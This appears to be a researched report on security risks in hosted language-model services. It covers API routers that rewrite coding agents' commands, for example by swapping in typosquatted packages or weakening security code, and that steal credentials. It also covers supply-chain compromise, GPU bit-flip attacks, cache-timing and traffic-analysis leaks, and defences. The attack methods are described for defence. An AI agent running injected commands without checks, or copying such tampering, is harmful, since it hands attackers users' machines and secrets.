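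The first bug's reach also varied by platform, affecting at most 0.18% of requests for Sonnet 4 on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud. A customer who compared Bedrock with Anthropic's own service in late August could have found a difference and blamed Amazon, even though Anthropic's service had the larger fault.

Anthropic's own tests missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of high demand. Outsiders can't check this, but the company gives enough technical detail to make bugs a convincing explanation.

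A product can get worse while the model behind it stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced complaints about its coding tool to three changes in the product. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Later that month, an update meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for a long time, instead cleared it at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. In April, an instruction to write shorter answers reduced the score on one internal evaluation by 3%. Anthropic reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. The programming interface was unaffected, so customers who tested the model there would not have found the decline that users of the coding tool had correctly reported.

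Early notices of such problems can be too vague to help. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected parts of its programming interface, but minutes after the first notice it didn't yet specify whether the answers were worse or just slow. A customer whose test failed that morning would have had good reason to wait before drawing conclusions.

### Why identical requests get different answers

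The shop would still need statistics if it switched off the random draw. With *greedy decoding*, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same model should always give the same answer, but in practice it doesn't. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of two models, all with greedy decoding. The answers from the services never exactly matched those from the copies.

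One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. Processors keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of such additions, and their order can depend on the type of processor, the software and the number of other requests handled at the same time.

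The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. If "working" has a probability of 0.4001 and "business" 0.4000, a rounding difference can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the answer may differ. So an honest host could give the shop two different answers to the same question on the same day.

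Statistical tests remain useful despite rounding differences. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of NVIDIA processor, both their test and the distance test reported a difference in fewer than 15% of trials. That is somewhat above the intended 5%, but far below the rate of 94% or more that both tests gave for Llama-3.2-3B at two commercial hosts. Cai and colleagues are more pessimistic, because differences in serving software can produce large distances even at a reputable host.

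### After a failed test

A shop that tests its host every week at a false-alarm rate of 5% should expect two or three false alarms a year (52 × 0.05 = 2.6). If it runs a second test with new questions after each failure and acts only when both fail, it should expect one false alarm about every eight years (52 × 0.05² = 0.13 a year). Repeating the test reduces only errors due to chance, and a missing space or a hidden instruction will cause a failure every time. The shop should therefore also check the formatting, ask the host about its settings and precision, and run the same test on a second host.

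Zhang and colleagues recommend a stricter procedure for researchers who use resellers. It combines a fingerprint test, the distance test, repeated exams and a check of who owns the business, and the researcher avoids any service that fails even one step. At the false-alarm rates in their trial, the first two steps alone would reject about 7.5% of honest services if their errors are independent. That rate is acceptable for a researcher who can choose another service, but failing one step is not enough evidence to publicly accuse a company of fraud.

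## What can intermediaries do to requests and answers?

Even if the furniture shop confirms that its requests reach the right model, it can still receive an altered answer. A router handles every answer in plain text before passing it on, so its operator could change one word in one answer out of a thousand. The statistical tests that detect model substitution would almost certainly miss such a rare change.

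A changed word does more harm when software acts on it. An *agent* is a model connected to software that carries out its tool calls, returns the results to the model and repeats this until the task is finished. A coding agent's tool calls can run commands, edit files and install software on a programmer's computer with the programmer's permissions.

Suppose the shop's programmer asks a coding agent to connect the assistant to a delivery company's website. The model answers with the command "pip install requests", which installs a popular Python package for fetching web pages. A router could change this to "pip install reqeusts". If an attacker has registered a package under the misspelt name, the agent installs the attacker's code. The command is valid and uses the same public library of packages, so a filter that checks only web addresses would let it through. *Your Agent Has a Middleman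 You Didn't Vet* (2026), an account of research on such attacks, reports that the bad package also stays in the computer's cache for later sessions.

A router's operator can also do harm without changing requests or answers. Coding agents send the contents of programmers' files, which often include passwords and access keys, through the router to the model. The operator can copy these credentials without leaving any trace in the traffic.

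The customer may not know how many routers handle a request. A reseller might buy access from a larger reseller, which sends requests through OpenRouter to the company running the model. The customer chooses only the first of these companies, but all of them can read and change the messages.

### A test of 428 routers

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, published in April 2026, Liu and colleagues looked for routers that do this. They bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and from shops built with Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public online communities.

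The researchers opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent to it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do little damage. The agent worked on randomly selected programming tasks and ran every command it received, while they monitored its files, programs and network connections. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it replaced a command or package with one that an attacker controlled. They also planted decoy credentials in the traffic, including AWS access keys and the key to a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

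| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The router put malicious code into a command | 1 | 8 |
| The router did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used a decoy AWS key after it passed through | 0 | 17 |
| Someone took the decoy Ethereum | 0 | 1 |

One of the two conditional routers did not attack during the first 50 requests, so a customer who tried it with ten would have found nothing wrong. The other attacked only when the agent was running commands without asking permission and the project was written in the programming language Rust or Go. Other routers may have had conditions that the tests never met, so nine could be an undercount.

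The credential figures are harder to interpret. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the theft of a key doesn't show which router stole it. If the tested router forwarded requests to a second router, the second one may have copied the key. It is also unclear which router stole the Ethereum, which was worth less than $50.

About 2% of the routers altered commands, but this figure doesn't apply to routers in general. The researchers sampled cheap resellers and free services, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, where problems are most likely. They did not test OpenRouter or other established commercial services, or routers that companies run for themselves, as PayPal does. The paid sample is also too small to show whether paying helps. One of its 28 routers was malicious, which even in a random sample would be consistent with a true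 rate anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. The study does show that these attacks happen, including on paid routers.

### A leaked key and some decoy routers

Router operators can get into trouble without attacking anyone, for example by using a stolen access key. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators visit. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and the traffic included more than seven sessions of the coding agent Codex. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator or someone else had used the key.

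They also set up decoy routers with weak security on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Other people then routed model traffic through the decoys, which processed about 2 billion tokens. The traffic contained 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, along with 99 credentials.

The people running these sessions probably didn't know that their code was passing through a researcher's machine. In 401 of the 440 sessions (91%), the agent was running commands without asking permission, so an attacker in the same position could have added a command. These were all people whose traffic ended up on badly secured routers, and users of coding agents in general may be more careful.

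### Do coding agents run the altered commands?

A router can deliver a malicious command without the agent running it. Liu and colleagues found that altered tool calls reached four agents in a valid format almost every time, but did not measure how often the agents' permission prompts or sandboxes would stop those calls.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, measured the effect of inserting malicious tool calls into software development sessions. They wrote 400 such calls, 100 each for running harmful code, adding faulty code, stealing private data, and installing or spreading compromised software. For each of three real bugs from open-source projects, they recorded a normal session, then replayed it with one malicious call inserted at a random point. This kept the model's other answers the same, so any difference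 came from the inserted call.

The tests covered four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) and four ways of inserting a malicious call. The simplest method replaced the model's whole answer. The most sophisticated had the same model generate a new answer that led naturally to the malicious call. Each combination of agent and method had 1,200 runs (400 calls, each tried on three tasks), for a total of 19,200. The agents blocked none of the malicious calls.

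This is less surprising given that the researchers had set the agents to run everything without asking. It is more worrying that stricter settings also blocked nothing. Claude Code has a planning mode in which it should only read files, but that restriction is an instruction to the model, so it had no effect on a malicious call that came from the router. Other settings ask a model to review risky commands first, but the review request travels through the same router, whose operator can tamper with that too.

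The study used only three tasks. It also left out Claude Code's default setting, which asks the user to approve actions, so it doesn't show how often a person would notice the malicious calls. But users can't count on failed tasks to alert them, because in a comparison of four models, the malicious calls lowered the share of tasks completed by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

### Weakened code that passes its tests

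In *Rewriting the Response Path*, first published in May 2026, Luo, Zhang and colleagues studied changes that a programmer may be less likely to notice than a command to download a strange program. After the model writes correct code, their router weakens one line. It can also send the altered answer back to the same model, at the customer's expense, to make the surrounding explanation match. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because it receives no such request before it writes the code.

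In one demonstration, Claude Code fixed a bug in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The router changed one line so that a site would no longer neutralise harmful code entered by a visitor. The ordinary tests still passed because they checked only whether the feature worked and did not test its security. The agent reported a successful fix. The same thing happened with all five models tested.

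The researchers repeated this on 12 Django bugs with five models. After the router interfered, 69.0% of the patches failed a hidden security test, compared with 10.5% without interference. Only 51.7% of the altered patches passed the ordinary tests, although the abstract suggests that every patch that failed the security test passed them. The share of altered patches that passed the ordinary tests but failed the security test must therefore be between about a fifth and a half. The result was clearer on a larger set of programming exercises, where 99.7% of the solutions that passed the ordinary tests contained the weakened code.

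The attack also works outside programming. On a set of tasks for other kinds of agents, the router redirected the agent 89.1% of the time. For the furniture shop, a refund could go to the wrong account while the assistant tells the shopper that everything is in order.

In Luo and colleagues' own results, the distance test for model substitution flagged 54.2% of the sessions in which the router had also had the explanation rewritten, although they say that nobody can catch this tampering afterwards. The rewriting also roughly doubles the tokens used for each altered answer, which a customer might notice on the bill, but only after the agent has run the command.

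### How attackers compromised LiteLLM

A router can also be dangerous even if its developers are honest. LiteLLM is a popular open-source program that companies use to run their own routers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public repository that "pip install" downloads Python packages from.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traces the attack to Trivy, a program LiteLLM used to scan its own software for security flaws. LiteLLM's build system did not fix which version of Trivy to use, so it ran a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lasting passwords for publishing new releases. The compromised scanner could read these passwords, and the attackers used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly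 to PyPI.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions searched the computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what they found to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's but did not belong to the project. They did not affect customers of LiteLLM's own cloud service or companies that used its official ready-made installation, which specifies the exact version of each component.

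LiteLLM says that the malicious packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's longer time is more plausible, because PyPI received the first report of malware only after 1 hour 19 minutes. The number of victims is unknown, because one company's automated systems may download the same package many times. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically.

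Liu and colleagues claim instead that the attackers used "dependency confusion", tricking an installer into fetching a public package in place of a private one with the same name. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* repeats this claim. The developers' account of stolen publishing passwords is more detailed and draws on an investigation of their own systems. They report that the attackers stole credentials, not that they rewrote answers, although attackers who control a router's software could do both.

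LiteLLM has since separated the steps of its build and started replacing its long-lasting passwords with temporary ones and signing its ready-made installations so that users can check where they came from. PyPI advises users to install only package versions that are at least a few days old. A three-day wait would have protected users from this attack, but it would delay urgent security fixes unless users make an exception for them.

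A customer should respond differently to a dishonest router than to a compromised one. The shop can avoid many dishonest routers by dealing only with a company it can identify and sue. That wouldn't have helped with LiteLLM, where the remedy was better control over software updates. A company that runs its own router is also responsible for fixing its flaws. In August 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw that let any user with a valid login make the router send its provider keys to a server the user chose. A fix was already available, but each company had to install it.

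### Comparing the defences

The simplest protection is to connect directly to the provider. Customers who need a router can check commands before running them, ask for answers signed by the provider, or use a router that runs inside protected hardware.

| Defence | What it stops | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Reading and changes by any router | A separate account and request format for each provider | Mistakes or misconduct by the provider |
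| List of approved websites and packages | Downloads from anywhere else | Someone has to maintain the list | Harmful edits to files, attacks through approved sites, copied secrets |
| Review by a second model | Some malicious commands | Extra model calls and blocked harmless commands | Commands the reviewer misjudges, copied secrets |
| Tool calls signed by the provider | Changes to tool calls | The provider has to take part | Changes to ordinary text, and copied secrets unless the request is also encrypted |
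| Router in protected hardware | Reading and changes by the router's operator | Special hardware, and no translation or filtering of messages | Message sizes and timing, physical attacks, the provider |

A direct connection is the best choice for the furniture shop, which uses one model and gains little from a router. It is much less practical for PayPal, which depends on its router to manage more than 100 models. Users in countries where the provider doesn't offer its service may be unable to connect directly.

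### Checking commands on the customer's computer

Liu and colleagues tested a program that blocks downloads from unapproved websites and installations of unapproved packages. It stopped all 1,000 malicious commands in their test and blocked only 1% of the harmless ones. It would block a misspelled package name such as "reqeusts" if only the correct spelling, "requests", were on the approved list. However, it stopped no attacks when the attacker put the malicious code on an approved website or placed it on the computer beforehand.

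A similar list did much worse in the study by Fu and colleagues, blocking 31% to 44% of malicious calls. The two studies used different attacks. Liu and colleagues' 1,000 commands contained changed web addresses or package names, which are what the list checks. A quarter of Fu and colleagues' calls added faulty code, which may contain neither.

Fu and colleagues also had a second model review each command, this time over a direct connection that the router couldn't tamper with. The reviewing models blocked 39% to 64% of the malicious calls, depending on the model and the method of attack. They also interrupted normal work, since 9% to 53% of the commands they blocked were harmless. Commands that edited existing files never triggered a review, so this defence would probably miss a weakened line of code like the one in the Django example.

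Asking the user to approve each command adds another check, but a tired programmer could easily overlook two swapped letters. A sandbox limits the damage if a bad command gets through. Neither stops a router from copying secrets, because the secrets leave the computer before there is any answer to check.

### Answers signed by the provider

Checks on the customer's side can only flag commands that look suspicious. If the provider signs each command, the customer can verify whether it is the one the provider sent. Email companies already use signatures in a similar way to show that a message came from the domain it names.

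Luo and colleagues built one such system, sign-c. Suppose the model tells the shop's assistant to refund 240 euros for order 5512. A program at the provider's end takes the parts of the answer that determine what the software will do, such as the tool's name, the amount and the account. It puts them into a standard form and hashes them. It signs this hash together with a hash of the request and numbers identifying the conversation and turn. A small program on the shop's side recalculates the hashes from what the shop sent and received. If a router has changed the account number, the hashes don't match and the program rejects the tool call. The conversation and turn numbers prevent a router from reusing an old, genuine refund instruction.

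The system doesn't sign the whole answer because honest routers often change spacing or the order of fields, which would make the signature invalid. The shop's program has to know in advance that the provider signs its answers, or a router could remove the signature unnoticed. The program can get the provider's public key directly from the provider's website or come with the key included.

In tests on new-api, a widely used open-source router, sign-c rejected every altered tool call and none of the 694 genuine answers. It added about 3 milliseconds to requests that typically took the model 17.8 seconds, so the delay is no reason for a provider to refuse to adopt it.

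The system doesn't sign ordinary text, so a router could still change "within five working days" to "within five weeks". The researchers also didn't test routers that translate between different companies' formats. PayPal's router does this, and it sometimes adds data to a tool call's ID, which sign-c signs. PayPal would probably have to check the signature at its router before making any changes.

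Signing alone doesn't keep a request secret, because the router can still read it. Luo and colleagues add optional encryption that hides the message but leaves the model's name readable, so that the router can still direct the request. This encryption would also stop a company's own router from filtering out personal data, unless the company filtered the request before encrypting it.

No large provider is known to sign its answers in a way that customers can check. Liu and colleagues found none in April 2026, and *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, which its author rewrote in October, still says that providers have yet to introduce signing. *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register* (Flores, 2026), an August proposal for an internet standard, also says that recipients cannot establish which model produced an answer.

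Some smaller companies sign their models' answers. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* says every answer from its EigenAI service carries a signature covering the model's name, the prompt and the output. Phala runs a gateway that issues signed receipts for the exact request and answer. A signature shows that the message came from the company and that nobody has changed it since, but a company could still sign an answer from a cheaper model than the one the customer requested.

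### Routers sealed in protected hardware

Customers don't have to wait for providers if they can verify what the router does. In June 2026, Xie and colleagues presented AEGIS, a router that handles messages inside a trusted execution environment. A program on the customer's computer checks the router's attestation before sending anything. The router's operator still manages accounts and billing but sees only encrypted messages.

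The part that handles the messages has 851 lines of code, few enough for a customer to inspect. Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of its security rules and asked two coding agents to find them; one found eight and the other found all ten. The list of permitted destinations is also part of the attested software, so the operator can't redirect messages to a server of its own.

In tests, the attacks described by Liu and colleagues, including changed package names, conditional attacks and theft of credentials, all worked against an ordinary router. AEGIS blocked them all. It added about 6 milliseconds per request and required no changes from the providers.

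AEGIS achieves this by forwarding messages exactly as it receives them, so it can't convert a request from OpenAI's format to Gemini's or replace a shopper's card number with an invented one. Adding such features would mean more code for customers to inspect, and attestation would no longer show that the message had arrived unchanged. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, the number of tokens and the chosen provider. The design doesn't protect against physical attacks on the hardware or dishonest providers.

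The routers that most need sealing are the least likely to adopt it, since an anonymous reseller that makes money by copying keys has no reason to install AEGIS. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that protections will work only if users, routers and providers each benefit from adopting them, and proposes introducing them in stages that each bring an immediate benefit. Large customers could create such a benefit by refusing to use routers without attestation. A reputable router company might then gain business by offering it, but customers who choose a router only for its low price would remain exposed.

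## Can one customer reach another's data or the shared model?

A shop that connects directly to its provider doesn't have to worry about routers, but it still shares the provider's machines with other customers. One of them might be a rival that wants to read the shop's prompts, or a criminal who wants to change the model's answers.

Providers keep customers apart in several ways. A *container* packages a program with the files it needs and hides the rest of the machine from it. All the containers on a machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core or in the software that sets up containers can let a program escape. A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system, which usually makes escape harder. Access rules determine which accounts can open which files and databases. The processor also stops each program from reading another's memory.

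A customer often doesn't need a whole graphics processor (GPU), so several may share one. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes two ways to do this. With time-slicing, customers take turns of about a quarter of a second, and their data can stay in the same memory between turns. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature instead gives each customer a separate part of the memory.

A hosted model often processes requests from many customers at the same time, using a single copy of its parameters. No container or virtual machine separates the customers at that point, so the provider's software must track which text belongs to whom. But customers who can only send text have far fewer ways to attack than customers who can run programs.

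### Models that break out of their containers

Some services let customers upload their own models, and many model files can contain program code. In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share and run models. Wiz used code in the model to break out of its container and take over the service that ran customers' models. The Information reports that Wiz could read and edit the private models other customers had stored there.

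Wiz then found a similar problem at Replicate, which runs models that customers package with an open-source tool called Cog. According to The Hacker News (2024), an attacker could have accessed the prompts and results of every Replicate customer. If the furniture shop's assistant had used Replicate, the attacker could have read the message about order 5512, even though the shop had never uploaded any code.

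The third service was SAP AI Core, where companies build AI applications that use their business data. SecurityWeek reports that Wiz found five flaws and used them to reach customers' data, including their credentials for AWS, Azure and SAP's own cloud. An attacker with those credentials could have moved from the AI service into a customer's other systems. TechRadar's *SAP's AI Core platform has some worrying security flaws, so patch now* adds that attackers could have altered stored software packages, which might have spread malicious code to other customers.

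Nobody is known to have misused these flaws before the companies fixed them. Cyber Security News says that no customer data was compromised at Replicate, and TechRadar knew of no victims at SAP. The Information reports only that hackers could have stolen from Hugging Face. According to TechTarget, Hugging Face did detect suspicious activity in June 2024 and had to reset keys, but the activity was in Spaces, a different part of its platform.

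Wiz's *SAPwned* argues that AI services are especially prone to such failures because running a customer's model amounts to running the customer's code. Wiz sells cloud security, so it benefits from customers' concern, but three successful break-ins support the argument well. The argument applies much less to services that accept only text.

A flaw in a widely used component can expose many providers at once. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives programs in containers access to GPUs. In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described a flaw in how the toolkit handles hooks, small programs that run while a container is set up. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* explains that an attacker needed only a three-line container file and a malicious program library to gain full control of the host machine. On a shared machine, the attacker could then have read or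 changed other customers' data and models.

The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. As of 18 July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation in the flaw's public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025). That was within days of Wiz's announcement, so it is weak evidence about what happened later.

Flaws also turn up in the software that runs the models. In August 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) told users to update Triton Inference Server, which many companies use to serve models. The advisory lists the affected versions but not what an attacker could do.

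### Changing a model by disturbing its memory

An attacker may be able to damage another customer's model without escaping from a container. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in tightly packed rows. If a program opens one row often enough, charge leaks from nearby rows and a 0 can become a 1, or the reverse. This attack, called *Rowhammer*, has worked on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. GPUHammer was the first version to work on the memory of a separate graphics card.

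Lin, Qu and Saileshwar attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. Its memory restores the charge in every row about every 22 milliseconds, and to flip a bit, an attacker has to open a row at least 12,300 times before that happens. The memory has a defence that tracks up to 16 frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours. The researchers overwhelmed it by opening 24 rows in turn, which still left enough time to open each row about 16,000 times. They spent roughly 30 hours on each of four sections of memory and found eight bits they could flip.

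Flipping one bit can ruin a model if the bit is in the wrong place. The models in the experiment stored each weight as a 16-bit number with a five-bit exponent. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768.

The researchers tested this on five image-recognition models, trying up to 50 positions for each bit flip and reporting the worst result. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.02%. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 71% to less than 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Two other bit flips landed in less important parts of the numbers and had almost no effect.

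The attacker had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, with time-slicing and without error correction. The attack also relied on a memory manager that immediately gave freed memory to the next program, which let the attacker place the victim's weights on a vulnerable row. Someone who only sends prompts to a chatbot doesn't have this control. The researchers found no bit flips on an A100, a server GPU with a different type of memory, or on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU. They didn't test language models.

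NVIDIA recommended *error-correcting code* (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. ECC slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. It stopped GPUHammer, but stronger attacks soon followed. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of bit flips each attack produced on the same type of card with ECC switched off.

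| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000 |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 |

GPUThor flips many more bits because it spends less time on decoy rows and opens the rows next to its target 6.6 times as often. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes fall in the same block. Two flips in a block stop the GPU until someone resets it, which the researchers caused about once an hour on an A6000 with ECC on. With three flips, the memory may change the data to a wrong value while trying to correct it, without warning.

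The researchers also used GPUThor to give an ordinary program full control of the host computer, despite ECC. They spent four days looking for suitable bits, then gained free access to the GPU's memory in less than two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says that this worked on four types of card, but the researchers tested it with ECC only on the A6000. They used the other three through a cloud provider that didn't let them switch ECC on, so a customer of that provider couldn't have followed NVIDIA's advice to use it.

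NVIDIA has since changed that advice. It now recommends combining ECC with hardware controls that limit which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach, and monitoring memory errors, according to OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers. OSG warns that a driver update alone won't solve the problem. For now, the danger is greatest on shared workstation cards. GPUThor caused no bit flips on the tested GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, the kind that large language models usually run on.

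### Learning about a prompt from response times

A customer who can only send text can still learn something about other customers' prompts by timing the answers. Prompt caching speeds up the answer when a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, so when customers share a cache, a fast answer means that somebody recently sent the same opening.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. A "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. An "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and the researchers measured the time until the first token arrived. They also timed completely new prompts for comparison. Because the letters were random, nobody else could have put the same opening in the cache.

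The researchers collected 250 timings of each kind and compared them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 70% of the repeated openings but only 20% of the new prompts get an answer within 0.4 seconds, the gap at that point is 50 percentage points. The researchers reported a shared cache only if chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one measured less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings of each kind, that threshold is a little under 30 points.

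A test based on response times detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's Claude shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies had stated. The test could also miss a cache, as it did at DeepSeek, which openly used one.

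If a rival suspected that the furniture shop used a well-known template for its refund instructions, it could have used a shared cache to check, by sending the template and timing the reply. A fast reply would have shown that someone had used the template recently, but not who. Short guesses, such as a shopper's name, would rarely have worked because the cache saves too little time on short text.

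Recovering an unknown prompt is much harder. An attacker would have to guess it one token at a time, and a single mistake makes all later guesses fail. Even with 99% accuracy per token, the chance of getting 100 tokens right is only about 37%. Each guess also enters the cache, so repeating it no longer shows whether anyone else sent it. Gu and colleagues failed to extract prompts this way, but they don't rule out that others will succeed.

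The researchers told the providers about their results in October 2024, and at least five providers made changes, such as separating the caches of different organisations. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the results came out.

A router can undo this separation. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) ran a similar test on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. All three kept caches separate when two customers connected directly. When they connected through OpenRouter, both used OpenRouter's account, so the provider treated them as one organisation. At Fireworks, the average wait fell from 0.428 to 0.386 seconds when another OpenRouter customer had already sent a prompt with the same opening. Groq reports how many tokens came from the cache, so an attacker there wouldn't need to measure the wait. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of the test requests reused another customer's prompt.

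The sharing stopped when customers gave OpenRouter their own keys for the provider. Fahey warns that attackers could reconstruct whole prompts and credits Gu and colleagues with showing this, but Gu's team reported the opposite. The demonstrated risk is that an attacker can confirm a good guess at a prompt.

### Learning the topic from encrypted messages

Someone who isn't a customer can also learn about a conversation by watching the network. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not their length. If every encrypted piece is 100 bytes longer than its text, "five" takes 104 bytes and "working" takes 107. The sequence of sizes and pauses depends on what the model is writing about.

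*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that a program could recognise a topic from this pattern. The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to every model they tested. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained programs to pick out the money-laundering conversations. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of the training to test the programs on unfamiliar wording.

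For 17 of the 28 models tested, the best program scored more than 98% on a measure that combines the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic and the share of conversations about the topic that get flagged. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%), possibly because these services send more tokens at a time.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that the observer would find 5% to 20% of the conversations on the topic without flagging any others. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same research, gives a range of 5% to 50%.

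These projections are fragile because even a few false alarms can outnumber the correct flags when a topic is rare. A program that raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 0.026% (3 ÷ 11,716, the usual 95% limit). At that rate, it would raise about 2.6 false alarms in 10,000 conversations. If only one of those conversations was on the topic and the program had a 20% chance of finding it, fewer than one flag in ten might be correct. Microsoft also cautions that the amount and variety of its data limit the estimates. However, a government that collected far more traffic could train a better program and might tolerate some false alarms.

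OpenAI responded by adding a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of an answer, which hides the length of the words. Azure copied the method, and Mistral added a similar one. Microsoft says xAI has also deployed protection, and that the attack is no longer a practical risk on Azure, Microsoft's own service. McDonald and Bar Or found that random padding, larger groups of tokens and fake messages all weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely. A shop that doesn't need answers to appear word by word can avoid most of the problem by sending each answer in one piece.

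### How customers find out about flaws

A cloud provider can fix a flaw in its own machines without telling anyone, whereas the developer of software that customers install has to tell them so that they can update it. But customers of a cloud provider may still need to know, because fixing a flaw doesn't secure anything already stolen. A company whose AWS credentials were exposed through SAP AI Core would need to know about the flaw to replace those credentials, even after SAP had fixed it.

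Customers often wait months for this information because researchers usually report a flaw privately first and give the company time to fix it.

| Flaw | When researchers reported it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| SAP AI Core | January and February 2024 | SAP fixed all five flaws by 15 May |
| Shared prompt caches | October 2024 | At least five providers made changes |
| GPUHammer | 15 January 2025 | NVIDIA confirmed it and asked for the code to stay private until 12 August |
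| Shared caches through OpenRouter | 14 November 2025 | OpenRouter asked to see the code but did not reply after receiving access |
| GPUThor | 29 April 2026 | NVIDIA published a notice on 21 August |

Delaying publication of a flaw protects customers if the provider can fix it in the meantime, but helps them less when they have to act themselves. For almost four months, NVIDIA knew about an attack that defeated ECC, while a company renting out shared A6000 cards could still believe that switching on ECC was enough. Publishing the attack immediately would also have helped criminals, but NVIDIA could have advised customers sooner not to share these cards with strangers, without explaining how the attack worked.

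Public records are also incomplete. The flaw in NVIDIA's container software has a CVE number, which security teams can use to track it. GPUThor has no CVE number because Rowhammer is a general weakness of memory chips, so a company that searches only for numbered flaws could overlook it.

The reward a provider offers for reporting a flaw can show how seriously it takes that flaw. Heise's *GPUBreach* reports that Google offered $600 for that attack, compared with up to $43,000 for some serious flaws in its Chrome browser. Google may have judged correctly that few of its cloud customers were at risk. But such a small reward gives researchers who can choose what to study little financial reason to spend months on shared GPUs.

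### Does a large provider keep customers apart better?

Large providers had mixed results in the caching audit. Google and Amazon showed no sign of caching in the 2024 tests, but neither did several much smaller companies. Microsoft and OpenAI were among the seven providers with a shared cache. The AI service of SAP, one of the world's largest software companies, exposed customers' credentials. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a flaw that let a customer's custom job reach a software store inside Google.

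Large providers have an advantage once they know about a problem. OpenAI could separate its caches or pad its answers for every customer at once. This supports the argument that central control makes repairs faster, although SAP's repairs took about three months.

The same evidence gives customers less reason to rely on providers to find flaws. Outside researchers found the problems at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, as well as the shared caches and the GPU attacks. Whisper Leak is an exception, since Microsoft's own staff discovered it and warned competitors. Providers may find and fix many other flaws without announcing them, so the share they catch themselves is unknown. Published research also overstates how often separation fails, because teams that fail to break into a service are less likely to write about it.

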